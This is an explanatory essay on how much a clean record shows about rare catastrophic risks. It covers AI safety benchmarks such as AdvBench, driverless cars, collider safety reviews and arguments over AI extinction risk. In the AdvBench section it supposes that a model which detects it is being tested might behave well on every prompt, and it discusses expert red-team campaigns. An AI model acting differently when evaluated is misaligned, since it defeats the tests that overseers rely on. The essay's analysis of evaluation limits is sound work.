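AdvBench, a widely used test, has 520 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of giving none on the whole test, and a model with a rate of 0.05% has a 77% chance. The likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is therefore 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test would still give the higher one a probability of 44% after seeing no harmful answers. The ratio is close to one partly because the two rates are similar. But even if the alternative were a model that never gives a harmful answer, the ratio would be 0.59,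 and the probability of the 0.1% rate would fall only from 50% to 37%.

The same test is good evidence about more common harms. A model with a harm rate of 1% would pass only about 0.5% of the time. A clean result is 0.07 times as likely at a rate of 1% as at 0.5%, so it would reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 7%. Kaur therefore disagrees with critics who think such tests are close to worthless. Rare harms require many more prompts. For a clean result to be 0.1 times as likely at a rate of 0.01% as at 0.005%, a company would need about 46,000 prompts, and for rates ten times lower it would need 460,000. Kaur uses 100,000 as an illustrative limit on what is feasible.

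These figures assume that the prompts are approximately independent. But test writers often produce many variants of one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Kaur gives the standard correction, which is to divide the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones. The upper limit on the harm rate then rises from about 0.6% to about 2%.

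The independence assumption fails more seriously if the model can detect when it is being tested. It might then behave well on every prompt for the same reason, and a thousand harmless answers would provide little more evidence than ten. Independent prompts can also still be unrepresentative. If the test omits a kind of request that real users make, a clean result sets no limit on how often the model responds harmfully to that kind of request.

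For rare harms, Kaur recommends a more discriminating test, because adding prompts helps so little. If a team of experts had attacks that succeeded against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign would give a likelihood ratio of 0.11, which is as strong as a clean result on about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 0.1% rate. Those percentages are invented, and measuring the real ones requires trying the attack on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur also warns that a hundred attempts in one campaign count as only one trial, because the experts choose each attempt in light of the last.

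### When the trials are not alike

The rule of three also assumes that the risk stays the same. In a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini says that the driverless-car calculation holds only if neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Waymo keeps updating its software and moving into new cities. If only the latest 50 million miles resembled today's driving, a record of no deaths over those miles would put the upper limit on the death rate at 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. Counting only those miles is surely too strict, since a new version of the software shares a lot with the old one, but there is no agreed way to decide how much of the old record still counts. Analysts whom Quartz (2026) cites also point out that the cars have driven only on urban roads that Waymo had already mapped, so their record is weak evidence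 about country lanes.

Our species' long survival has the same limitation. It is good evidence that asteroids and volcanoes are unlikely to wipe us out in any given year, but weaker evidence about nuclear weapons, which are only 81 years old, and engineered viruses, which are newer still.

Years can be a misleading unit even when nothing much has changed. The danger of nuclear war is probably concentrated in a few crises separated by long quiet periods. If there had been 12 serious crises since 1945 (an invented number), the upper bound on the chance of a nuclear attack in any one of them would be 22%. A government that expects more frequent crises should use that figure, because the yearly bound of 3.6% assumes crises will come at the old rate.

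### Disasters that leave nobody to record them

A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, so no history that people can read will include one. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this gap in the record the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of such disasters.

Ćirković and his co-authors based their argument on a simple model. Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening in some period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it if it happens. Out of 100 such histories, 50 have no catastrophe, 5 have one that people survive, and 45 have one that nobody survives. Only 5 of the 55 histories with survivors, or 9%, contain a catastrophe. Survivors who took that frequency as the risk would estimate it at 9% when it was really 50%. The more lethal the catastrophe, the larger the error, and if nobody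 ever survives one, survivors' records will never contain one. Ćirković and his co-authors thought this might affect estimates of the risk from asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, among other things.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas replied in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that there is no such bias. The dispute is over whether survivors should treat their own survival as given or as part of the evidence. Take a catastrophe that always kills everyone, and compare a 50% chance of it with a 1% chance. If survival is given, a clean record is certain in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record does not favour either risk. But beforehand, survival had a probability of 50% in the first case and 99% in the second, so the fact that people are alive favours the lower risk by about two to one. A clean record would show the same about a catastrophe that people could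 survive, so the rule of three needs no correction.

Somebody who plays Russian roulette 20 times with one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, spinning the cylinder before each shot, has under a 3% chance of surviving. A player who survives without knowing whether the gun held one bullet or none can therefore reasonably conclude that it was probably empty, even though only a survivor could draw any conclusion.

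The argument is harder to settle if there are many inhabited planets. With enough of them, some will survive at almost any level of risk, so the existence of survivors is not evidence that the risk is low. But this planet's survival is still more probable if the risk is low, and philosophers disagree about whether survivors should reason from the fact that their own planet survived or from the fact that some planet did. Thomas seems right, at least if there is only one inhabited planet. Some evidence avoids the dispute because it would exist whether or not anyone on Earth had survived. For example, craters on the Moon record large impacts, and cosmic rays give physicists a natural record of violent particle collisions.

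### Getting more out of a clean record

The rule of three uses only the number of trials, but people usually know more than that. Before the new contrast agent was tested, a doctor might have expected its risk to be about the same as the old one's, 0.15%, and been 95% sure that it was below 0.75%. Winkler and colleagues show that after 167 patients without a reaction, this doctor should be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%, whereas the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%. They consider it more candid to use such an informative prior than a supposedly neutral one, which may assume a 50% chance that more than half of all patients will react.

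The conclusion then depends on the prior, and almost entirely so when the risk is very small. Littlewood and Strigini consider someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million. The tester can conclude this only if they believed more or less the same thing before the test. That belief may be well founded, but the test adds very little evidence for it.

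Less serious events can provide more data. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles would be enough to compare injury rates, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 85%. This is encouraging about deaths too, provided the cars have not replaced common accidents with rare, unusually lethal ones.

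Near misses are harder to interpret. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The episode is evidence that false alarms occur, which should raise an estimate of the risk, but also that a person can stop one from leading to war. Analysts can use both facts by breaking a disaster into steps and estimating the probability of each.

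Suppose a group of reactors has run for a total of 4,000 years without a meltdown. The rule of three puts an upper limit of 3/4,000, or 0.075%, on each reactor's yearly risk of one. Suppose also that the main cooling failed 40 times in those years and the backup worked every time. Main cooling then fails in about 1% of reactor-years, and the 40 successes put an upper limit of 3/40, or 7.5%, on the backup's failure rate. Multiplying these gives the same 0.075%, so counting the near misses does not lower the limit. Lowering it would take separate evidence about one of the two systems. If engineers also tested the backup 3,000 times without a failure, the limit on its failure rate would drop to 0.1%, and the limit on the risk of a meltdown would drop to about one in 100,000 a year.

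This multiplication is valid only if the backup is no more likely to fail when the main cooling fails. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar problem in software, citing experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program so that one version could work where another failed. The versions tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, so using several of them improved reliability much less than if their failures had been independent.

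Estimating the chance of a disaster by breaking it into steps also requires some evidence about each step. Engineers can test a backup pump thousands of times, but nobody can run trials of the last step in a catastrophe that would kill everyone, so the estimate for that step has to come from theory.

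## Can scientific argument rule out a catastrophe that has never happened?

The fullest attempts to rule out such a catastrophe concern particle colliders. In the summer of 1999, newspapers reported fears that a new collider near New York might destroy the Earth, and before anyone switched it on, physicists had to explain why it would not. They had no past disasters to count, so they argued from physical theory and pointed out that nature had been producing similar collisions for billions of years with no visible ill effect.

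The machine was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The laboratory's director asked four physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek, to review three possible disasters:

- **Strangelets.** The quarks in ordinary matter are of two kinds, up and down. A strangelet would be a lump of matter that also contained many strange quarks. If strangelets were stable and negatively charged, one could attract a positively charged nucleus, absorb it, and keep growing until it had converted the whole planet.
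- **Vacuum decay.** Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If so, a violent enough disturbance might create a bubble of lower-energy vacuum, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.
- **Black holes.** A collision might squeeze enough energy into a small enough space to form a black hole, which would then swallow the matter around it.

### Theory, the Moon and the stars

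Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. Even if all the energy of a collision ended up in the smallest volume the nuclei could occupy, gravity there would be too weak to form a black hole by a factor of about 10²². A disaster caused by strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter, would require that strange matter is stable, that strangelets last long enough to do damage, that they are negatively charged, and that a collision can make one. The four physicists thought each of these unlikely, especially the last. Strangelets would be cold and dense, while the collisions are extremely hot, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Using data on how nuclei form in earlier experiments, they estimated that a typical dangerous strangelet would appear about once in 10⁴⁶ collisions, while RHIC was due to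 produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

Their other argument used cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had applied the same argument to vacuum decay in 1983. In the part of the universe from which a bubble could have reached us by now, cosmic rays have collided at RHIC's energies roughly 10⁴⁷ times. Since we are still here, none of those collisions can have started a bubble. The risk from RHIC is therefore at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶, or 2 × 10⁻²⁶ if only nuclei as heavy as gold count.

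For strangelets the comparison with nature is less exact. The Moon has no atmosphere to protect it, and iron nuclei from space have struck iron on its surface about 10²⁸ times, yet it has not turned into strange matter. But a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet produced would move at high speed and might break up before it stopped. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. So collisions at Brookhaven could, at least in principle, cause a catastrophe even though similar collisions have left the Moon intact.

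Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to close this gap. They considered rare head-on collisions in space between cosmic rays of similar energy, which could also leave a slow strangelet behind. The strangelet would drift in the surrounding gas until a star formed from that gas, then destroy the star in something like a supernova. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, so strangelets cannot be destroying stars more often than that.

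The table gives the resulting limits on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years. The last column multiplies each limit by the six billion people then alive.

| Evidence and assumption | Risk bound | Expected deaths if the risk equalled the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron hitting iron, at lower energies than RHIC's | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Moon: gold-like nuclei hitting iron, at lower energies | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
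| Moon: iron hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon: gold-like nuclei hitting iron, at RHIC's energy | None | – |
| Supernovae: strangelet destroys the Earth quickly | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Supernovae: strangelet takes up to a billion years | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |

The Moon figures come from the revised version of the Brookhaven review. The original, in 1999, gave limits ten times as high. All four limits rest on the Moon's survival and differ only in which collisions count as similar enough to RHIC's. The most similar collisions give no limit, because too few gold-like nuclei of that energy have hit the Moon.

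The supernova argument is just as sensitive to its assumptions. Dar and his co-authors calculated that it would be about 53,000 times weaker for lead collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was then building. That would put the limit at about 1 in 1,000 over ten years. But they added that if iron nuclei produce strangelets as readily as lead nuclei do, the argument becomes about 100 billion times stronger, and the limit would fall to 1 in 100 trillion.

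### Kent's objections

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent thought both groups had misunderstood their own numbers. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), he stresses that the figures are bounds, not estimates. A bound of 1 in 50 million is consistent with a risk of zero, which Kent agrees is the true value if current theory is right. But anyone who relies on the bound alone should ask whether they would go ahead if they knew the risk was exactly 1 in 50 million.

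Some of the reassurances from 1999 fail that test. Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". If the risk equalled their upper limit, a run of that length would have a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

In a note added in 2015, Kent guesses how careful physicists came to write this. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be around e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, effectively nil. The Moon's survival therefore seems overwhelmingly reassuring. But if the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets would be only one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving. Its survival rules out a near-certain disaster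 but is only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000. By the 95% standard of the rule of three, the Moon limits in the table should be three times as high.

Kent also multiplied the limits by the number of people alive to get upper limits on the expected deaths, shown in the last column of the table. He doubts that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and argues that a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad. Álvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists behind the supernova limit, called this multiplication "absurd". It is a normal step in risk analysis, though, and Kent seems right to insist on it, because a risk that one person could reasonably ignore may not be negligible when everyone on Earth shares it.

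His other main objection, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000), is that nobody can claim a limit of 1 in 50 million without being at least that sure of every assumption behind it. He describes several ways the supernova argument could fail. A strangelet that lasted, say, a year would have time to start consuming the Earth but would decay long before a star formed around it. A strangelet in space might absorb hydrogen and turn into something harmless, or the recoil from its own decays might speed it up until it broke apart in a collision. Kent does not claim that any of these is likely, only that neither group had shown them to be unlikely enough.

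The Brookhaven physicists removed the reassuring descriptions of their limits, accepted that sufficiently pessimistic assumptions could defeat all the limits based on strangelets in nature, and went back to relying on theory. They fairly replied that an assumption that defeats the Moon argument does not make it any easier for RHIC to produce a strangelet. Losing a bound leaves people knowing less about the risk without raising it. Kent allows that relying on theory may be defensible, but objects that the public had heard a different argument and that, as he understands it, the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the original version.

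### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

Relying on theory has its own dangers. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how the safety argument about black holes at particle colliders kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make one. Two years later, two teams of theorists showed that the LHC might make them if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances. A 2003 CERN report argued that such black holes would be harmless because they would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nearly all physicists accept but nobody had observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned whether black holes evaporate.

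Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculate that cosmic rays have already put the Earth through the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. This is some reassurance, but speed is again a difficulty, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might be slow enough to stay.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, dealt with these weak points by assuming that the favourite argument was wrong. They gave several reasons for thinking that tiny black holes would evaporate, and then supposed that they would not. Their analysis went roughly as follows:

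1. Most black holes made by colliding quarks would start with an electric charge. Matter slows any charged particle in a well-understood way, whatever is inside it. The Earth would therefore stop the lighter charged black holes that cosmic rays make, and the Sun would stop the heavier ones. Both bodies have survived for billions of years, so these black holes are harmless or do not exist.
2. A black hole could escape this argument by losing its charge without evaporating. The two processes depend on similar quantum principles, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory that allowed one without the other. They assumed that it happened anyway.
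3. How fast a neutral black hole would grow depends on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop mattering and gravity becomes ordinary again. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would need longer to do serious damage to the Earth than the solar system has left.
4. If the distance is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would get stuck in white dwarfs, which are extremely dense dead stars, and would destroy them far sooner than a billion years. Astronomers can see white dwarfs older than that.

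The ranges in the last two steps overlap, so every distance falls under at least one of them. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the worst case for their conclusion, in which black holes grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in a star. They made a further check using neutron stars, which are denser still. They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", and gave no probability.

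This argument is much stronger than the one from 1999, because a disaster would require several separate pieces of physics to be wrong. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga disputed it, arguing that the danger remained, and by Johnson's account Giddings and Mangano answered some but not all of his points. The conclusion also applies only to a particular range of energies, so when physicists proposed a collider about seven times as powerful, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) had to work through the question again in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*.

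### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

However good a safety argument is, it may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to very small risks. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that this is one in a billion, that there is a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and that the risk would be one in a thousand if there were one. Then

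P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a trillion would barely change the total, so the physicists would do better to look for mistakes.

Known error rates help in judging whether one in a thousand is a reasonable figure for serious flaws. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, although lives depend on the arithmetic. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying. The supernova argument about RHIC had around 30 steps,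 so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere.

These figures show that mistakes are common, but most do not overturn a conclusion. Kent, for example, accidentally doubled one of the Brookhaven limits in his 2003 paper. He corrected the error in 2015, after Johnson queried it, and it made no difference to his argument. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that particle physicists may also be more careful than the average author of a medical paper.

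Researchers can find it hard to agree even on what counts as a flaw. Ord and his co-authors say that RHIC ran for five years on a flawed safety case, because the original argument ignored that nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005 and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year. But if Teruji Thomas is right that survivors can treat their own survival as evidence, the original argument didn't need this correction.

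The hardest number in the formula to estimate is P(X | not A), the risk that would remain if the argument were unsound. Nobody has a good way to measure it, and it may be tiny. If someone found a fatal error in the white dwarf calculation, few physicists would start to worry about the LHC, because they would still expect black holes to evaporate. The table changes only this number and keeps the others from the example.

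| Risk if the argument is unsound | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

So the formula cannot show that a collider is dangerous. But it does mean that readers can accept a safety report's estimate of one in a billion at face value only if they already think the risk would be well below one in a million without the report's argument, in which case they hardly needed the argument.

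The scope of A also matters. If A is only the calculation about white dwarfs, error rates for scientific papers are a fair guide to P(not A), but the risk if A fails is small because the argument from evaporation would remain. If A is the entire case for safety, the risk if it fails is larger, but an error in one paper would not make A false. An analyst who combines the high error rate of a single paper with the high risk that would follow if the entire case were wrong will exaggerate the danger.

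Some people object that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can be completely certain that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and his co-authors answer that there is no known way for a dropped pencil to do that, and that holding on to it seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own reasoning. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's one-in-a-billion estimate is right, the remaining 10% chance of a one-in-a-million risk raises the total to about one in ten million.

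### Two calculations about bombs

At Los Alamos in the 1940s, physicists considered whether an atomic bomb might set off a chain reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller argued that such a reaction would die out, because heated air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusing nitrogen nuclei could release it. Kent finds this argument convincing, but notes that they admitted the reaction might spread in some more complicated way and thought further work highly desirable. Governments have since set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions without igniting the atmosphere.

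The report did not give a probability. Yet the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent found no basis for such a number in the report. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, and Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Compton's number was worse than no number because it made a theoretical argument look like a measured risk.

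The other calculation was wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers, also at Los Alamos, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. As Ord and colleagues explain, the designers understood the basic physics but had left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

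The same laboratory produced both calculations, and the stakes were high each time, so the kind of claim probably explains better than expertise or seriousness why only one of them held. The designers who predicted the yield had to include every important reaction and get its size about right. Konopinski and his colleagues needed only to show that a burning atmosphere would lose more energy than it gained, and they could make generous allowances for what they did not know. Such an argument can survive many errors of detail, but it could still have failed if they had overlooked an important reaction, as happened at Castle Bravo. Nothing in the report could have completely excluded that possibility.

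### Making a mistake less dangerous

The best protection against a hidden flaw in an argument is a second argument that does not share it. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 1 in 1,000,000. If both depend on an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, that chance rises to at least 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher. The case for the LHC is much stronger because it combines quantum theory with the ages of stars. But Kent warns that the two kinds of argument are never fully independent, because evidence from the stars also relies on some theory.

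Reviewers can share blind spots too. In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units failed violently in a test. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built it, said the designers had missed "some very simple balance of forces" and that four engineering reviews had also missed it. The safety review by Ellis and colleagues had five authors, four from CERN's theory division, including Mangano, whose paper the review relied on. Ellis later called such reviews "a foregone conclusion" because, in his view, the cosmic-ray argument always settles the matter.

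None of this shows that the review was wrong, and reviewers with no stake would have been hard to find, since by CERN's own count half of the world's particle physicists go there for their research. As a remedy, Kent suggests having one team make the case for safety and another try to refute it. Critics from the same field may still want the experiment to go ahead, but they will at least have been told to look for flaws.

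Critics can do this only if the authors state their assumptions, which also lets later experiments test them. The Moon argument depended on the assumption that collisions between iron nuclei resemble those between gold nuclei. RHIC later collided copper, which is close to iron, and Ellis and colleagues report that the results fitted the same model as those for gold. They also planned to test that model on the LHC's first thousand or so heavy-ion collisions, early in the experiment. That is a sensible precaution if the danger grows with the number of collisions, but it would not help if the first collision could be fatal. RHIC's reassuring data about copper also came only from running the machine whose safety was in question.

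## How sure must one be before acting as if there were no risk?

Arthur Compton may have made up his figure for the risk of the first atomic test, but the limit he reportedly set on acceptable risk, three in a million, was a standard of proof. He could not have chosen that limit from physics alone, because it depends on how bad a mistake would be.

### Inductive risk

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argues that every scientist must decide how strong the evidence has to be before accepting a hypothesis, because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. The required strength depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We should want to be very sure that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a poison, and can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wanted to know what standard the designers of the atomic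 bomb had used.

Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Institutions differ in which of these errors they try harder to avoid. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, points out that emergency rooms tolerate many false positives to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts tolerate some false negatives to avoid convicting the innocent.

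Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Suppose the hypothesis is that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A doctor about to inject children needs more confidence in this than a vet about to inject pet monkeys, so no single decision to accept or reject it can suit them both. The scientist should report a probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide what to do. Jeffrey admitted that science did not appear to work this way, since textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations without giving their probabilities.

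Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can just report probabilities. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98%. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives the more practical answer that scientists make fallible choices long before they have a probability to report.

Her example is a 1978 study of dioxin by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists have examined the same slides of rat livers three times and counted a different number of tumours each time. The third time, in 1990, seven experts disagreed so much that they decided by majority vote. A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as cancer will produce more false positives and fewer false negatives than one who counts them all as harmless. Hiding the doses from the pathologists could not fully solve this, because other visible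 liver damage could reveal which rats had received higher doses. A regulator who receives only the final probability cannot see any of these choices.

The study also had only 50 female rats at each dose. If the lowest dose caused cancer in an extra 1% of rats, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the 50 was affected. Scientists still disagreed about whether dioxin had a safe dose, and limits were about 100 times higher in countries that assumed it did than in countries that assumed it did not.

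Douglas thinks the consequences of an error affect how much evidence scientists should ask for but are never themselves evidence, so scientists may not believe whatever suits them. Jeffrey's advice is still good, but limited. For example, the pathologists could have reported the borderline slides separately so that a regulator could see how much depended on them, but they would still have had to decide which slides were borderline. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends a similar conclusion about scientists who advise governments.

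### A simple threshold

Suppose that a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, which will otherwise happen with probability p. The costs are:

| | The danger is real | There is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | C | C |
| Forgo it | L | 0 |

The precaution costs C either way, and forgoing it costs p × L on average. It is therefore better to forgo the precaution only if

p < C/L

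The threshold is 5% if the loss is 20 times the cost of the precaution, and one in a million if the loss is a million times the cost.

The same evidence can easily meet the first standard and fail the second. If a search has a 90% detection probability and a 5% false-alarm rate, finding nothing gives a likelihood ratio of 9.5. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance of a harmful effect should lower that to 4.3% after this result. A ministry deciding whether to spend $1 billion on retraining to prevent $20 billion in lost earnings could then reasonably decide not to, because the chance is below the break-even point of 5%. But 4.3% is about 43,000 times too high for the second standard, which is one in a million. To get there from 30%, the ministry would need a likelihood ratio of about 430,000, which means a search that misses only about two harmful effects in a million.

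When everyone's life is at stake, a harm can plausibly cost a million times as much as the precaution against it. If we value each of eight billion lives at $1 million, which is far less than American agencies have generally used, human extinction would cost $8,000 trillion, a million times as much as an $8 billion precaution. An ordinary search for harm will not lower the probability of harm from 30% to one in a million. Anyone who wants to forgo such a precaution needs a good reason to think the danger was extremely unlikely to begin with, and must allow for error in that reasoning.

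The formula assumes that the precaution works completely. If the precaution would remove only a tenth of the risk, the threshold is ten times higher. The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing a hundred lives as equivalent to losing one life for certain, though many people would pay more to avoid the chance of the larger disaster. Still, it shows that the threshold depends on the precaution. The same person can sensibly ignore a risk when considering an expensive measure and take it into account when considering a cheap one, just as Jeffrey's doctor and vet can treat the same vaccine differently.

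### Big bang, low bar

In 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price thought that its editors had overlooked a basic rule of risk management, for which he suggests the slogan "big bang, low bar". The argument of Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024) runs roughly as follows:

1. The worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it.
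2. If AI caused human extinction, that would be about as bad as a disaster can be.
3. We can therefore ignore this risk only if it is extremely small. As a very crude upper limit, Price suggests 1 in 10 million, roughly the chance of a serious accident on a commercial flight.
4. Some of the leading scientists in the field say that the risk is real, and people's estimates of it are far above that limit.
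5. Those who dismiss the risk have not shown that it is below the limit, or allowed properly for the chance that they are wrong.
6. We should therefore not ignore it.

The first premise is the C/L threshold in words. The number in the third premise is only illustrative, since the aviation figure is a risk per flight and Price does not say whether the limit for AI applies to a year, a model or the whole future. That number is also not especially strict, because with eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction equals 800 expected deaths.

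The argument depends most on its fourth premise. Price compares the AI scientists to the engineers who warned in 1986 that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle *Challenger* fail. Their managers overruled them, and seven people died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the agency put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The *Challenger* engineers had designed the system they were worried about, whereas AI scientists are warning about machines that do not exist yet, and major figures stand on both sides of the AI debate.

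Disagreement among experts gives only weak support for dismissing the risk. If half the experts say 1% and the other half say zero, a reader who trusts them equally should estimate the risk at 0.5%, which is 50,000 times Price's limit. To get below the limit, the reader would have to be almost certain that the first group was wrong.

The conclusion is modest, though, because taking a risk seriously may mean funding research and watching for warning signs, which is inexpensive. Someone could accept the whole argument and still oppose a ban on advanced AI, because a ban would make C far larger.

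### If the precaution is dangerous too

Drastic precautions may carry catastrophic risks of their own. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They add in a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

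The threshold can take account of this. If a precaution removes a risk p but adds a risk q of an equally bad catastrophe, it is better to forgo it when

p < q + C/L

If L is a million times C and q is one in a thousand, the money hardly matters, and the decision depends on which course carries the lower risk. A ban on AI research, for instance, might add risks of its own by driving the work into secret military laboratories or depriving doctors of a tool they need in the next pandemic.

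The cautious option is therefore not necessarily the safe one. But q is also a catastrophic risk, and people who cite it need evidence for it. A reader who commented on the 2024 essay reasonably asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could say that restrictions were likely to raise the risk if they thought such probabilities were too unreliable to use. Price's argument is strongest for precautions for which q is plainly small, such as better security for hospitals and power grids. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

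### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss can justify acting on any probability, it seems anyone can make us do anything. In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a mugger who has forgotten his weapon, so he asks Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but however small a probability he gives to the promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make up for it.

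Price replies that we should ask whether the people raising the alarm have relevant expertise, which the mugger does not. Price adds that people's estimates of the risk from AI are not tiny, so the argument does not depend on tiny probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor see more danger in this kind of argument than Price does. They point out that some people count all the human lives that might ever exist, which makes extinction so bad that preventing it would always come first.

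Capping L reduces the difficulty but does not remove it. Even if extinction is counted as a loss of $8,000 trillion, the formula implies that you should give $10 to any stranger who says the money will save the world, provided the chance that he is right is better than 1 in 800 trillion. Hardly anyone could defend a probability that precisely, and philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

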